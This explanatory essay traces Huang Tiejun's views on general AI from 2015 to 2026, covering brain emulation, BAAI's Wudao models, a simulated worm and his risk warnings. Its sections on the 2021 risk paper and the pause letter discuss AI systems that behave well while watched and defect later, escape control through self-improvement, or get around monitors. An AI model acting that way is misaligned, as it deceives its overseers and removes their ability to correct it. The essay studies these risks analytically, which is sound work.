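# Huang Tiejun's views on general AI and its risks, 2015 to 2026

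## Who Huang Tiejun is, and his early case for copying the brain (2015 to 2019)

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) is a professor of computer science at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, 智源研究院), a nonprofit research institute that opened in 2018. He received his doctorate in pattern recognition in 1998, worked on video coding, and by 2017 headed the university's computer science department. He led BAAI from its start as its 院长, which English texts translate as director, dean or president. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a March 2023 report by Zeng and Sun, still calls him dean, and he became chairman later. BAAI is nicknamed the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the military school that trained a generation of Chinese officers, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Logogram. In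 May 2025 Huang said BAAI's task was to do work that universities cannot do and companies are reluctant to do (Peking University Brain-inspired Lab, *News & Updates*, 2025).

Huang's subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the wide range of tasks people can do. Chinese writers often call it strong AI (强人工智能), a term that also tends to imply consciousness. Huang uses the two terms interchangeably and expects such a machine to be self-aware. Superhuman AI exceeds people in all or nearly all abilities. Brain emulation, the route to AGI that Huang favoured in these years, means copying a brain's structure and signalling in software or hardware closely enough to reproduce its abilities.

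### The essay of January 2015

On 7 January 2015 the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* (中华读书报) printed an essay by Huang titled "Can humans build a 'super brain'?" He answered yes. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain, because engineers could approximate the brain either in hardware or in a simulation. On this view, the brain is a material object that thinks, so a close enough copy should think too.

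Huang expected the copy to overtake the original because it would be made of better materials. Sensors can already be finer than eyes and ears, and electronic components can in principle be smaller and faster than neurons. The machine could also run without rest or death, connect with any number of others, and redesign itself to become more capable, which English-language writers call recursive self-improvement. If this reasoning is right, a working copy could be made superhuman without any new idea about intelligence, by replacing the slow biological parts with better ones. Huang therefore held the premise behind his later warnings, that a mind like ours could run far faster than ours, before BAAI existed.

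Extrapolating from exponential trends in technology, Huang wrote in the essay that people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass humans, and he expected AGI on analogue, brain-like hardware around 2045. The 2025 forecast is hard to score because it concerns what people would know rather than what machines would do, and Huang named no test that would settle it. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil also gives 2045 as the year of the "singularity", the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows human intelligence. The singularity was not a respectable idea among Chinese computer scientists. In June 2015 the monthly magazine of the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computing, ran a column by William Wang (王威廉), then at Carnegie Mellon University. The column was titled *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory", 2015), and the question in its subtitle was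 whether the theory was science or junk. Wang was responding directly to an American blog post, popular on WeChat in translation that spring, and he complained that its hand-drawn charts had no data behind them. Huang's essay had appeared some weeks before the translation. Unlike the blogger, Huang based his confidence on a particular engineering programme, but the exponential curve he used to get his dates is open to the same complaint.

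In the 2015 essay, Huang was hopeful about what would follow. He thought a super brain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity could pass beyond its physical limits and merge into a grander course of evolution that the machine would carry on. He then allowed that he might be too optimistic and left the danger as an open question, writing that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He closed by encouraging readers to get on with the work, using Alan Turing's remark, put into classical Chinese, that we see only a short distance ahead but can see plenty there that needs doing.

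### How to build a brain without understanding it

Huang set out the engineering in a 2017 paper on what he calls the neurocomputer, a machine whose components imitate neurons and synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals). He distinguishes imitating the brain from imitating intelligence, which most AI researchers try to do by looking for a principle of intelligence and then writing programs that embody it. Huang grants that this approach has worked for arithmetic, symbolic logic and the Go program AlphaGo, but he thinks it is a mistake for AGI. He argues that finding the principle behind human intelligence is among the hardest problems people have ever faced, and that it makes little sense to start there when it might be possible to build AGI without solving it.

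Huang calls the alternative imitationalism. *Research on multimedia technology 2015* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2016), a review of brain-like computing, had already outlined the approach, which was to imitate the brain's structure, approximate its components, and surpass its intelligence. Training would do the work that programmers do now.

Imitating the structure means measuring it. Anatomists would have to record which neurons there are, which others each of them connects to, and how strong each connection is. Physiologists would have to record how each type of cell and synapse responds to input. Here the science is old and good. Huang cites the equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the giant nerve fibre of the squid:

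C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is the current coming in. Each of the other terms gives the flow of charged atoms through one kind of channel (sodium, potassium, or a general leak), where g is the channel's greatest conductance and E is the voltage at which its flow stops. The quantities m, h and n range from 0 to 1, describe how far the channels have opened, and depend on the voltage. When V rises high enough, the sodium channels open faster than the potassium channels can compensate, and the voltage shoots up and falls back in a spike. The equation reproduces the spike well, and writing it required no theory of what squid use spikes for. Huang proposes extending this approach to the whole brain.

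A conventional computer keeps its memory and processor apart and uses much of its time and energy moving numbers between them, whereas a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it. Huang reviews devices that could act as artificial synapses, including the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. If voltages V₁, V₂ and so on are applied to a row of memristors with conductances G₁, G₂ and so on, the output current is G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + …, which is the weighted sum a neuron needs, computed without fetching the weights from a separate memory. Past signals alter the conductances, so the device can learn. Artificial neurons can be made from phase-change materials, which crystallise a little with each pulse until they cross a threshold. Other groups have built neurons from ordinary digital circuits or simulated them on large arrays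 of conventional processors.

A machine assembled this way would start without any knowledge. Huang would give it sensors to perceive its surroundings and a body to act on them, then train it as an animal is trained. He expects autonomous intelligence to emerge from this training. As a precedent, he cites a series of robots that the biologist Gerald Edelman and his colleagues controlled with simulated nervous systems. Huang's neurocomputer would copy a kind of brain and learn from its own experience, unlike the brain emulation of science fiction, which moves a particular person's memories into a computer.

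The argument assumes that the measurements capture every detail that matters, and that the same structure under the same kind of training yields the same kind of abilities. Much of the second assumption follows from Huang's materialism. At the Global Artificial Intelligence Technology Conference in Beijing on 21 May 2017, another speaker doubted that anyone would accept a machine's affection as real. Huang replied that our own feelings are only appearances that nerve pulses produce. The exchange is in *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017), a transcript from the events site 活动家 (Huodongjia).

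The measurements are the weaker part of Huang's plan. Poo Mu-ming (蒲慕明) wrote in *脑科学研究的三大发展方向* ("Three directions for brain science", 2019) that neuroscientists understand well how single nerve cells encode and transmit information, but know little about the network structure of the whole brain and have only a crude grasp of perception, emotion, thought and consciousness. The appeal of Huang's plan is that it does not require an understanding of thought, but it does require knowledge of the network, because the network is what he proposes to copy.

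### The aeroplane and the fly

In his 2017 paper, Huang argues that building can come before understanding, and draws on engineering history, particularly the first aeroplane, to support this. The aeroplane is also the stock example used against him. On the conference panel, Luo Jiebo, a computer-vision researcher at the University of Rochester, pointed out that would-be aviators had always wanted their machines to flap, but the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew without flapping. Luo added that neural networks 150 layers deep work even though no human brain contains anything like them.

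Huang replied by using a fly as the comparison instead. An aeroplane can cross an ocean, he said, but it needs a runway and does one simple thing, while a fly with little more than a hundred thousand neurons can take off from anywhere, chase and dodge. He did not object to people building aeroplanes, but he wanted someone to build the fly as well. He also complained that people took "brain-like" to mean a machine that mimics human behaviour or feelings, when he meant a precise copy of the underlying neural network, so he had come to prefer the term "neuromorphic computing".

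The Wright brothers' work partly supports Huang's argument and partly counts against it. They flew in December 1903, before anyone had a satisfactory theory of why a wing lifts, which is Huang's point. But they copied birds selectively, adopting the twisting of the wing tips for control but not the flapping. They also had a formula to design by, lift = k × S × V² × C, where S is the wing's area, V its speed through the air, k a constant for air pressure, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. They could not have derived C from theory, so in 1901 they measured it for about two hundred small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and also corrected the accepted value of k.

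The wind tunnel comparison fits brain-copying poorly. Engineers can test a model wing the day it is made and see whether a change of shape helped, but nobody has a comparable test for a piece of brain. Suppose a neurocomputer has the right number of neurons but slightly wrong wiring, and it does nothing of interest. To work out which detail to correct, its builders would need to understand how the brain works, which is the question they had hoped to postpone. A partial solution, suggested by the fly Huang mentioned for another purpose, is to start with small brains, where the animal's behaviour is simple enough to compare with the machine's, and work upwards.

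His remarks about data on the same panel matter more for what came later. The chair had asked whether AGI would come from more deep learning on more data or from somewhere else. Most of the speakers thought data insufficient, and several said that children learn from a handful of examples. Huang disagreed. He argued that the structure that lets a child learn so fast is itself the result of training, with the whole history of life on Earth as the data, and that small samples are enough only for a learner that already has such a structure. He said big data, deep learning and neural networks were the right direction, but the networks of 2017 were not yet strong enough. On this view, copying the brain is a shortcut that takes over the result of evolution's training without repeating it. The view doesn't rule out reaching AGI without copying the brain, by training a large enough network on enough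 data. Huang said that in 2014 he had suddenly seen that brain emulation was a route to AGI, though not necessarily the only one, and that pursuing it was the thing most worth doing in his life.

Huang had the highest ambitions for AI of anyone on the stage. Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and former head of Google China, had listed six things beyond the reach of deep learning, including abstraction, self-awareness and emotion. Huang answered that since human intelligence manages all of them, a machine could too, and that Lee was using humans as the standard. Yan Shuicheng, who ran AI research at the security company 360, thought companies should stick to narrow applications and leave strong AI to universities. Chen Baoquan of Shandong University said that talking about strong AI too much might waste time. When a student asked where anyone would need a conscious AI, Luo, rather than Huang, raised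 the danger, saying that machines should not have consciousness unless we want them to wipe us out. Huang does not answer the student's question in the transcript.

### What the copy would take

A rough calculation shows how large a machine would be needed to copy the human brain. The brain has 60 to 100 billion neurons, according to an article on Huanqiu by the president of Zhejiang University. A chip that an IBM team described in 2014, one of those reviewed in Huang's 2017 paper, holds a million artificial neurons with 256 synapses each. Matching the brain's neurons alone would take 60,000 to 100,000 such chips. But a real neuron has at least a thousand synapses, so the whole brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴), and matching those would take roughly 390,000 chips. If each synapse passes one signal a second on average, the machine must deliver 10¹⁴ signals every second.

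The amount of computation needed depends on how faithful the copy has to be. Solving the Hodgkin–Huxley equation for one neuron takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, or 1.2 million per simulated second. Simulating 100 billion neurons in real time would therefore take 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, not counting synapses, which is a little more than the fastest supercomputer of 2017 could do. A cruder model of the neuron would need a hundredth as many operations, but nobody knows whether a brain simulated that way would still think.

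Mapping the brain seems to have been a harder problem for Huang than building the hardware. A complete list of 10¹⁴ connections, with an address and a strength for each, would fit into around 600 terabytes of storage, but in 2017 no laboratory had such a list for any animal with more than a few hundred neurons. The hardware also had far to go. The Huanqiu article, from 2021 or later, puts the largest brain-like computer on the order of 100 million neurons, about as many as a mouse has. Huang and colleagues had conceded in 2016 that a big gap remained between brain-like computing and practical use.

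The Chinese state was willing to pay for the attempt. The European Union and the United States had begun large brain projects in 2013, and China's five-year plan of 2016 named "brain science and brain-inspired research" among the country's major science projects. The project, which formally began in 2021 according to Huanqiu, funds both the study of the brain and machines that borrow from it. Huang belonged to the engineering side, and his 2017 paper acknowledges grants from the National Natural Science Foundation. In 2019 he, Yu Zhaofei and Liu Yijun published a further review of the ideas and architecture behind brain-like machines. Liu Yuqing (刘宇擎), Zhang Yuhuai and five colleagues, including Huang, wrote a 2021 paper on AGI risk, *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical countermeasures for the security risks of strong AI"). It cites the 2019 review when it suggests that a sufficiently detailed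 analysis of the brain might come within twenty years. That would be by about 2040, which leaves five years for building and training if Huang's date of 2045 is to hold.

### Zhou Zhihua's objection

By then Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, had argued against actively pursuing strong AI. His two-page article appeared in the January 2018 issue of the *Communications of the China Computer Federation*, and Huang replied at the same length in February. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, Zhou argued that recent progress had come from narrow AI, that mainstream researchers did not regard AGI as a direction for the field, and that they should not actively pursue it, given various concerns about it. Huang argued that humanity cannot be content with weak AI, that the evolution of intelligence cannot be stopped, and that the ultimate scientific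 questions, such as the mystery of consciousness, remain unanswered. One of the two men helped write this summary, which does not specify Zhou's "various concerns".

Even so, the two men were arguing past each other. Zhou makes a factual claim about what the mainstream does and a moral claim about what it ought to do. Huang's appeal to the great questions gives a motive for the research, but someone can accept that motive and still think the research dangerous. His claim that evolution cannot be halted is a stronger reply. If AGI will arrive whatever any one group of researchers decides, a group that abstains makes no one safer and loses whatever influence it might have had. But this is a prediction about people, and it weakens as more of them abstain. In a small field where a few laboratories hold most of the talent and money, a norm like the one Zhou proposed might have delayed AGI considerably,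 and Huang's reply, as summarised, gives no reason to doubt this.

Some later evidence favours Huang on the factual part. Between May and July 2021, Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid answers to a questionnaire on strong AI, which they defined by ability alone, as human-level AI together with superintelligence. Some 77% of respondents said it should be developed, as did 79% of a small group with honours from the main Chinese AI and computing societies or from BAAI. The sample was not random. The questionnaire circulated through WeChat, BAAI was among the bodies that invited the honoured experts, and Huang took part in the early discussions and helped with the outreach. Three years had also passed since Zhou wrote. Still, these results would be hard to reconcile with a norm against building AGI. In the same survey, 68% of all respondents and 72% of the honoured group said strong AI would pose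 an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of the whole sample, and just over half of the honoured group, believed both that strong AI endangers human existence and that people should build it.

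## BAAI's turn to large models, and the 2021 paper on AGI risk (2018 to 2022)

BAAI's original focus suited Huang. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) write that it was founded to combine neuroscience, cognitive science and information science in pursuit of strong AI and "super-brain" systems. They list it among the Chinese bodies that pursue general AI by studying the brain, but not among those that rely on data and computing power. But a year earlier, BAAI had announced what it called the largest AI model in the world, which was not a copy of any brain.

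Du (2021), in *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, reported that the institute ran several research programmes, with separate labs for deep learning, reinforcement learning and brain-inspired intelligence, and drew their researchers from Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The large models came from Tang Jie (唐杰), a Tsinghua computer scientist who was also BAAI's deputy director for academic affairs. In a podcast interview published in January 2022 and transcribed in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang dated the idea of training a model on all the world's data to 2018, and the project's official start to September or October 2020, a few months after the American company OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to testers. BAAI's chairman at the time, Zhang Hongjiang, a former Microsoft researcher who had led the project that produced the institute,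 also believed in scaling up models. Huang, the institute's director, therefore had a different plan from its chairman and its leading model-builder, and OpenAI had just set a strong precedent for theirs.

### Predicting the next token

A large model is a neural network with billions of parameters or more. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 learned by next-token prediction, also called the autoregressive method. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one.

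Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The worm crawls towards the food". The network receives "The worm crawls towards the" and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens, the scores might be 3 for "food", 1 for "light", 1 for "wall" and 0 for "of". To turn scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

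P(food) = e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 / 26.5 ≈ 0.76

"Light" and "wall" get about 0.10 each and "of" gets 0.04. The program compares this forecast with the actual next word. The penalty is −ln P(correct token), here −ln 0.76, or about 0.27. If the sentence had ended with "light", the penalty would have been about 2.3. An algorithm changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats over billions of tokens. To write text, the trained model picks a token from its forecast, adds it to the end, and forecasts again from the longer text.

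The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Predicting well across a whole library also requires more than grammar, since knowing something about worms helps to predict where the worm will go. Yuan (2025), in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？*, argues that models trained this way can learn enough from text to build an approximate model of the world, and could lead to AGI. Huang had allowed for such a route in his 2017 remarks on data and neural networks.

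Tang's team used a variant called GLM (General Language Model). The program blanks out a random stretch of text, and the model fills the gap one token at a time, using the words on both sides. *GLM-130B* (2022), a report from Tang's research group at Tsinghua, KEG, illustrates this with a Bob Dylan lyric, "Like a complete unknown, like a rolling stone". With "complete unknown" hidden, the model predicts "complete" and then uses it to help predict "unknown". Tang's reason for the change was that Google's BERT, which reads in both directions, was better at understanding text, while GPT-3 was better at writing it. GLM was meant to do both.

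### The Wudao models

In March 2021 BAAI announced Wudao (悟道) 1.0, a family of four models described in Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*. Wenyuan handled Chinese text. Wenlan, trained on 650 million pairs of images and captions, matched pictures with sentences. Wenhui wrote poems and drew pictures, and was meant to develop into a reasoning system. Wensu predicted protein structures. Wudao 2.0 followed at BAAI's annual conference on 1 June 2021. *全球最大智能模型“悟道2.0”在京发布* (Hua, 2021) reports that it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3 and more than the previous record, the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer. Tang put the training data at more than 1.5 terabytes of cleaned Chinese text, 1.4 terabytes of English text and 2 terabytes of images. The largest version ran on a Sunway supercomputer.

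The tenfold lead over GPT-3 in parameters is little evidence of greater ability, because the two designs use their parameters differently. GPT-3 is dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Wudao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel blocks (the experts) and a small gate that sends each token to only a few of them. The gate picks two in the example in *FastMoE* (2021), which describes the software that Tang's team wrote for training such networks. Google's version of this software needed Google's own chips, whereas FastMoE worked with PyTorch, a common programming framework, on hardware anyone could buy.

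Tsinghua KEG reports that the big model was built by extending a dense network of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. If the extension copied one part of the network 480 times, each expert had about 3.6 billion parameters and the shared remainder about 1.2 billion. A token sent to two experts would then pass through about 8.4 billion parameters, roughly a twentieth of the number GPT-3 uses per token. Extra experts can still store extra knowledge, but the group acknowledges in the same report that such models perform worse than dense ones of equal size.

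BAAI's reported results were mostly for the smaller models in the family. Its image generator CogView scored better than OpenAI's DALL-E on a standard set of captioned photographs, and another model beat OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching English captions to images. Tang said the team had never tested Wudao against GPT-3 because it could not get access to GPT-3. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (January 2022), a paper on a competing system, noted that no results from large-scale end-to-end training with FastMoE were available yet. Tang also said that in June 2021 his team had started training a model of 100 trillion parameters, just to prove that they could, and stopped before it had finished learning.

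In July 2022, GLM-130B allowed a direct comparison with GPT-3, which was by then two years old. Tsinghua KEG trained the dense model on computers lent by Zhipu AI, a start-up founded by Tang and his team. GLM-130B predicted the last word of an English passage correctly 80.2% of the time, against 76.2% for GPT-3, and scored slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge. The 2021 models had shown that a Chinese team could engineer very large networks, but evidence that its language models were as good as OpenAI's came only when the team gave up the trillion-parameter design.

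### What Huang said about large models

At the June 2021 launch, Zhang Hongjiang said that big models and big computing were the way to AGI. Huang gave Du a commercial reason for building big models, saying that however many there were, only the few biggest and best would end up in commercial use. He also thought that large models would not be enough for AGI. Wudao was BAAI's model of information. The institute was also building Tiandao (天道) for physics and Tianyan (天演) for life, and intended to eventually fuse all three.

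He made the economic case at more length in an interview published in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* in October 2021. A small model, he said, needs labelled data and a lot of manual tuning by scarce engineers, and a company must retrain it for each new use. A large model learns from unlabelled data and can handle many tasks with little or no further training, so a small business could use one without hiring specialists. He called it an "implicit knowledge base" that holds the essence of big data. The interviewer raised a worry from a recent Stanford report that every product built on a large model inherits its defects. Huang agreed that this was a problem for the whole field. He blamed bias on the training data, said that theory could not yet explain how deep learning worked, and added that larger models made flaws harder to find. He proposed better data, basic research, and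 training on images and video as well as text, but did not mention loss of control.

This was consistent with Huang's earlier view. He presented large models as useful infrastructure and as one ingredient of AGI, and he still expected biology to supply another. Running BAAI gave him reasons to praise its best-known product, but on the day of the launch he claimed less for it than Zhang did.

### The simulated worm

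The brain-copying work continued. Hannas and colleagues list a series of simulation platforms called Shenji (神机) among BAAI's recent output, and at BAAI's 2022 conference the Tianyan team presented a simulated roundworm, Tianbao (天宝) 1.0. The real worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is about a millimetre long and has only 302 neurons, few enough that biologists have mapped its wiring, but it can sense, flee, feed and mate. According to *Science and Technology Daily* in June 2022, the team had modelled all 302 neurons and their connections, with 106 of the sensory and motor neurons in high detail. They divided a single neuron into as many as 2,313 compartments and included 14 types of ion channel, extending the method Hodgkin and Huxley had used on the squid. The simulated neurons drove simulated muscles, which pushed against simulated water, and the worm crawled towards food and away from poison.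 It could not yet turn corners or avoid obstacles. The model was called MetaWorm abroad, and Technology Times (2022) reported Huang's claim that it was the most precise of its kind.

The project carried out Huang's 2017 programme, starting with a very small brain. He called it long-term but full of hope. The team would go on to the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the mouse and finally the human brain, which he described as a feasible path from living intelligence to AGI.

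Two and a half years later, on 16 December 2024, *Nature Computational Science* published the worm model as BAAIWorm, with a 3D body of 96 muscles that responds to a gradient of food, as the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* explains. When the researchers disturbed the simulated synapses, the worm's movement changed. Padraig Gleeson of University College London, who works on such models, called it "an impressive body of work". Its senses were still simplified. More important for Huang's plan, the team did not have a measured strength for every connection, so they adjusted the strengths and delays until the network's electrical activity matched recordings from real worms. Huang had wanted to copy the structure and let the abilities follow, but the team had to infer part of the structure from neural activity, even though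 the worm has only 302 neurons and the fruit fly has several hundred times as many.

### Sources of danger in the 2021 paper

Huang co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) for a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI security. The paper has a publication date of 1 June 2021, the day BAAI launched Wudao 2.0. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia Consulting, and several others later helped to translate it into English. The translation uses "security" for 安全 throughout, although the Chinese word covers accidents as well as attacks.

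For these authors AGI involves more than a wide range of abilities. They associate it with consciousness, values and a worldview, and speak of a "machine with a soul". They name the neurocomputer as a possible platform, and trace the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can explain.** If a neurocomputer diagnoses a patient, doctors can estimate from statistics how often it is right, but they do not know which factors it used, or whether noise in its signals affected the answer.
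- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket failed because a number was too large for the hardware to store. A wrong assumption in trading software contributed to a crash on Wall Street. Hackers could exploit similar faults in AGI.
- **Uncontrollable consciousness.** People can control the first version of an AGI, but it may then write the rules for its own development, improve itself faster than they could, and start making decisions of its own.

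Liu and colleagues propose to assess these risks by ability, motivation and behaviour. For ability, they borrow the roboticist Hans Moravec's picture of a landscape where higher ground stands for tasks that are harder for computers, and a rising sea for what computers can already do. The critical point comes when the sea reaches the design of AI. Motivation becomes a concern once a conscious machine surpasses people at everything, because nobody can then be sure it will keep obeying. On behaviour, they compare people and AGI to an employer and an agent. An agent that can plan may behave well while its employer is watching, so good conduct in early tests is weak evidence about later conduct. This is the most useful argument in the paper, and it applies to any capable system that can tell a test from real use, whether or not it is conscious. The scheme is unfinished as a method of assessment,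 because it has no scale, no thresholds and no procedure for deciding that a system is too dangerous.

### Countermeasures, and the debt to Bostrom

Liu and colleagues divide their countermeasures between research and application. In research, they want mathematical work on why deep learning succeeds, designs based on the brain, and standards for models, data and training. They would also give the machine two networks, one that holds its values and one that chooses its actions. Because the value network is hard to inspect, engineers would put explicit rules on the action network, and a separate monitor would interrupt any action that broke them. The measures for application include detecting faked videos, checking components from outside suppliers, training specialists and cooperating internationally. They complain that Chinese academics and companies pay more attention to developing AI than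 to its security.

Most of the paper's discussion of machines cleverer than people comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper takes from Bostrom the idea of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough not to, and four ways of choosing a machine's motives in advance. Designers can write down rules or goals (direct specification), give the machine modest ambitions (domesticity), start from a mind with acceptable motives and make it more capable (augmentation), or specify a process by which the machine works out the right standards (indirect normativity). The paper also repeats Bostrom's objections, such as that an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

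Their most distinctive claim is that AGI should hold human values itself, because rules cannot cover every situation. They first say that evolutionary algorithms, which generate candidate rules at random and keep the ones that score best, are a feasible way to give it these values. They add that reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour, could let values accumulate with experience. They then write that people acquire values through a mechanism that evolved over millions of years to fit the human brain, and that only whole-brain emulation could reproduce it. They name three obstacles to emulation: scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and running the model.

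*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* criticizes this passage as a ramble that recommends evolution and then rules it out. That is half right. Bostrom discusses the same methods one by one, and he raises the point about emulation only as an objection to copying the particular mechanism by which children acquire values. Read beside his book, the passage is a compressed list of separate options, and the contradiction mostly disappears. But Bostrom thought evolution was an unpromising method, because a search can find a design that meets the written criteria and defeats their purpose. The 2021 paper calls evolution feasible without addressing this objection.

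If the claim about emulation is true, it gives Huang's favourite route a safety argument that it had lacked, since a copied brain could be brought up as a child is. But people brought up with human values have also committed atrocities, and a copy running thousands of times faster would have far more power than any of them. Emulation would also help only if it arrived before other kinds of AGI. And even if the way humans acquire values is hard to copy, other methods could still work, because a machine may not need to acquire values as a child does to behave acceptably.

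### Where the argument breaks down

Liu and colleagues warn in their conclusion that if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion (rapid recursive self-improvement) follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". They use "default" to mean what happens if people do not prepare, and they want humanity to design a controlled explosion instead.

Their earlier sections support a weaker conclusion, that people could not verify the motives of such a machine and might not be able to stop it. In the introduction they write that the effect of its decisions on human interests "remains unknown". To get from unknown motives to certain catastrophe, they would need a reason why most goals lead to harm. Bostrom offers one that the paper leaves out, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference from people.

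The proposed remedy is also inconsistent. The paper says that AGI should serve people passively and should not learn on its own initiative. Yet it also treats rules for self-development as central to AGI's design, recommends methods that let AGI learn how to learn, and calls for a controlled intelligence explosion. One could reconcile these positions by allowing self-improvement in a closed setting and stopping it before release, but the paper does not propose this. If its point about early tests is right, it would also be hard to know when the system was safe to release.

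The 2021 paper's use of the word "consciousness" is also confusing. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that in one place the word seems to mean the ability to learn efficiently from few examples, which the 2021 paper's authors hope to develop. Elsewhere, consciousness is what makes a machine escape human control. Nothing in the account of self-improvement depends on a machine having experiences. A system that pursues goals and can rewrite itself would pose the same problem without them, and readers who take the word literally could conclude that an unconscious system is safe.

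Although BAAI was building language models, the 2021 paper's technical examples are image classifiers, image generators and neurocomputers, and GPT-3 and Wudao do not appear in it. Tang also treated general AI and language models as separate subjects. When an interviewer asked about the danger of superhuman machines, he said governments should do something about general AI, but "not for pre-trained models".

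### How much of it is Huang's

Huang is sixth of the seven authors, after Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin and Yu Zhaofei. The last is Gao Wen (高文), director of Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which also builds large models. According to Hannas and colleagues, Gao too doubted that conventional AI would reach general AI and was moving towards the brain-inspired approach. The paper does not list each author's contribution, so no particular sentence can safely be attributed to Huang.

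The paper still shows Huang's influence. It cites four of his publications, including his reply to Zhou Zhihua, the 2017 article on the neurocomputer, and the 2015 "super brain" essay, which is its reference for whole-brain emulation in the claim about values. That essay had already raised the idea that a machine could redesign itself and leave people behind, but in 2015 Huang left open whether angels or devils would come. In 2021 he put his name to a paper in which catastrophe was the default. He did so eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have first led him to take the danger seriously.

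## The public warnings of 2023 and 2024

### The pause letter

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Huang began to back public demands that laboratories and governments act on the risks of general AI. He signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model.

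The signatories, eventually 31,810, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that developers followed them. The signatories also wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They did not ask for a halt to AI research in general.

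*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* records Huang's signature but gives no reason for it. Other Chinese supporters of the letter gave quite different reasons in *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, which Communications Today reprinted from the *South China Morning Post*. Zhang Yizhe of the Nanjing University of Science and Technology did not agree with everything in the letter, but hoped the big companies that build language models would coordinate better. Cai Hengjin of Wuhan University thought only a couple of years remained before AI outgrew human imagination, and said people could not just pray that a stronger AI would remain compassionate toward them. Huang could have signed for either kind of reason.

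The pause would have barely restricted BAAI, because it applied only to models above the level of GPT-4, and Tang Jie's GLM-130B had only matched GPT-3 the summer before. BAAI could have kept training at full speed while its American rivals waited. Huang's signature is therefore weaker evidence of his priorities than it would have been if he had led a laboratory at the frontier.

It is also in tension with his 2018 reply to Zhou Zhihua, in which he argued that nobody can stop the evolution of intelligence. The two positions are compatible if a pause only delays the outcome and people use the delay to prepare. But the letter pointed out that society had already paused other dangerous technologies, such as human cloning, and anyone who accepts that precedent has to give up some of Huang's earlier fatalism.

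Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, said in a short statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a priority. Huang was not among the Chinese endorsers named in TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk, backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023), who were Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

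### Why a superior machine might escape control

Much of the programme at BAAI's annual conference that June covered the same subject. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened the conference by predicting that AGI systems would surpass human expertise in almost every field within ten years, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023).

Huang's own warnings from this period are harder to date. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him second-hand, usually without giving the occasion. He called AI scary because it is thousands of times faster than people and can learn "pretty much everything under the sun". In 2023 he said AI was already superhuman in some narrow respects. He repeated his 2015 point about sensors and added that language models had more general knowledge than any individual.

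None of these quotations contains the claim that superhuman AI may be uncontrollable. That claim is explicit in the joint texts he signed. The pause letter asks whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and describes laboratories racing to build systems that even their creators cannot reliably control. If his remarks are meant to support the same conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

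1. A machine can learn nearly everything that people know.
2. It can think thousands of times faster than people.
3. It can perceive the world more finely than people.
4. A machine with these advantages will outdo people at any task, including the task of getting around their controls.
5. Therefore people could not control it.

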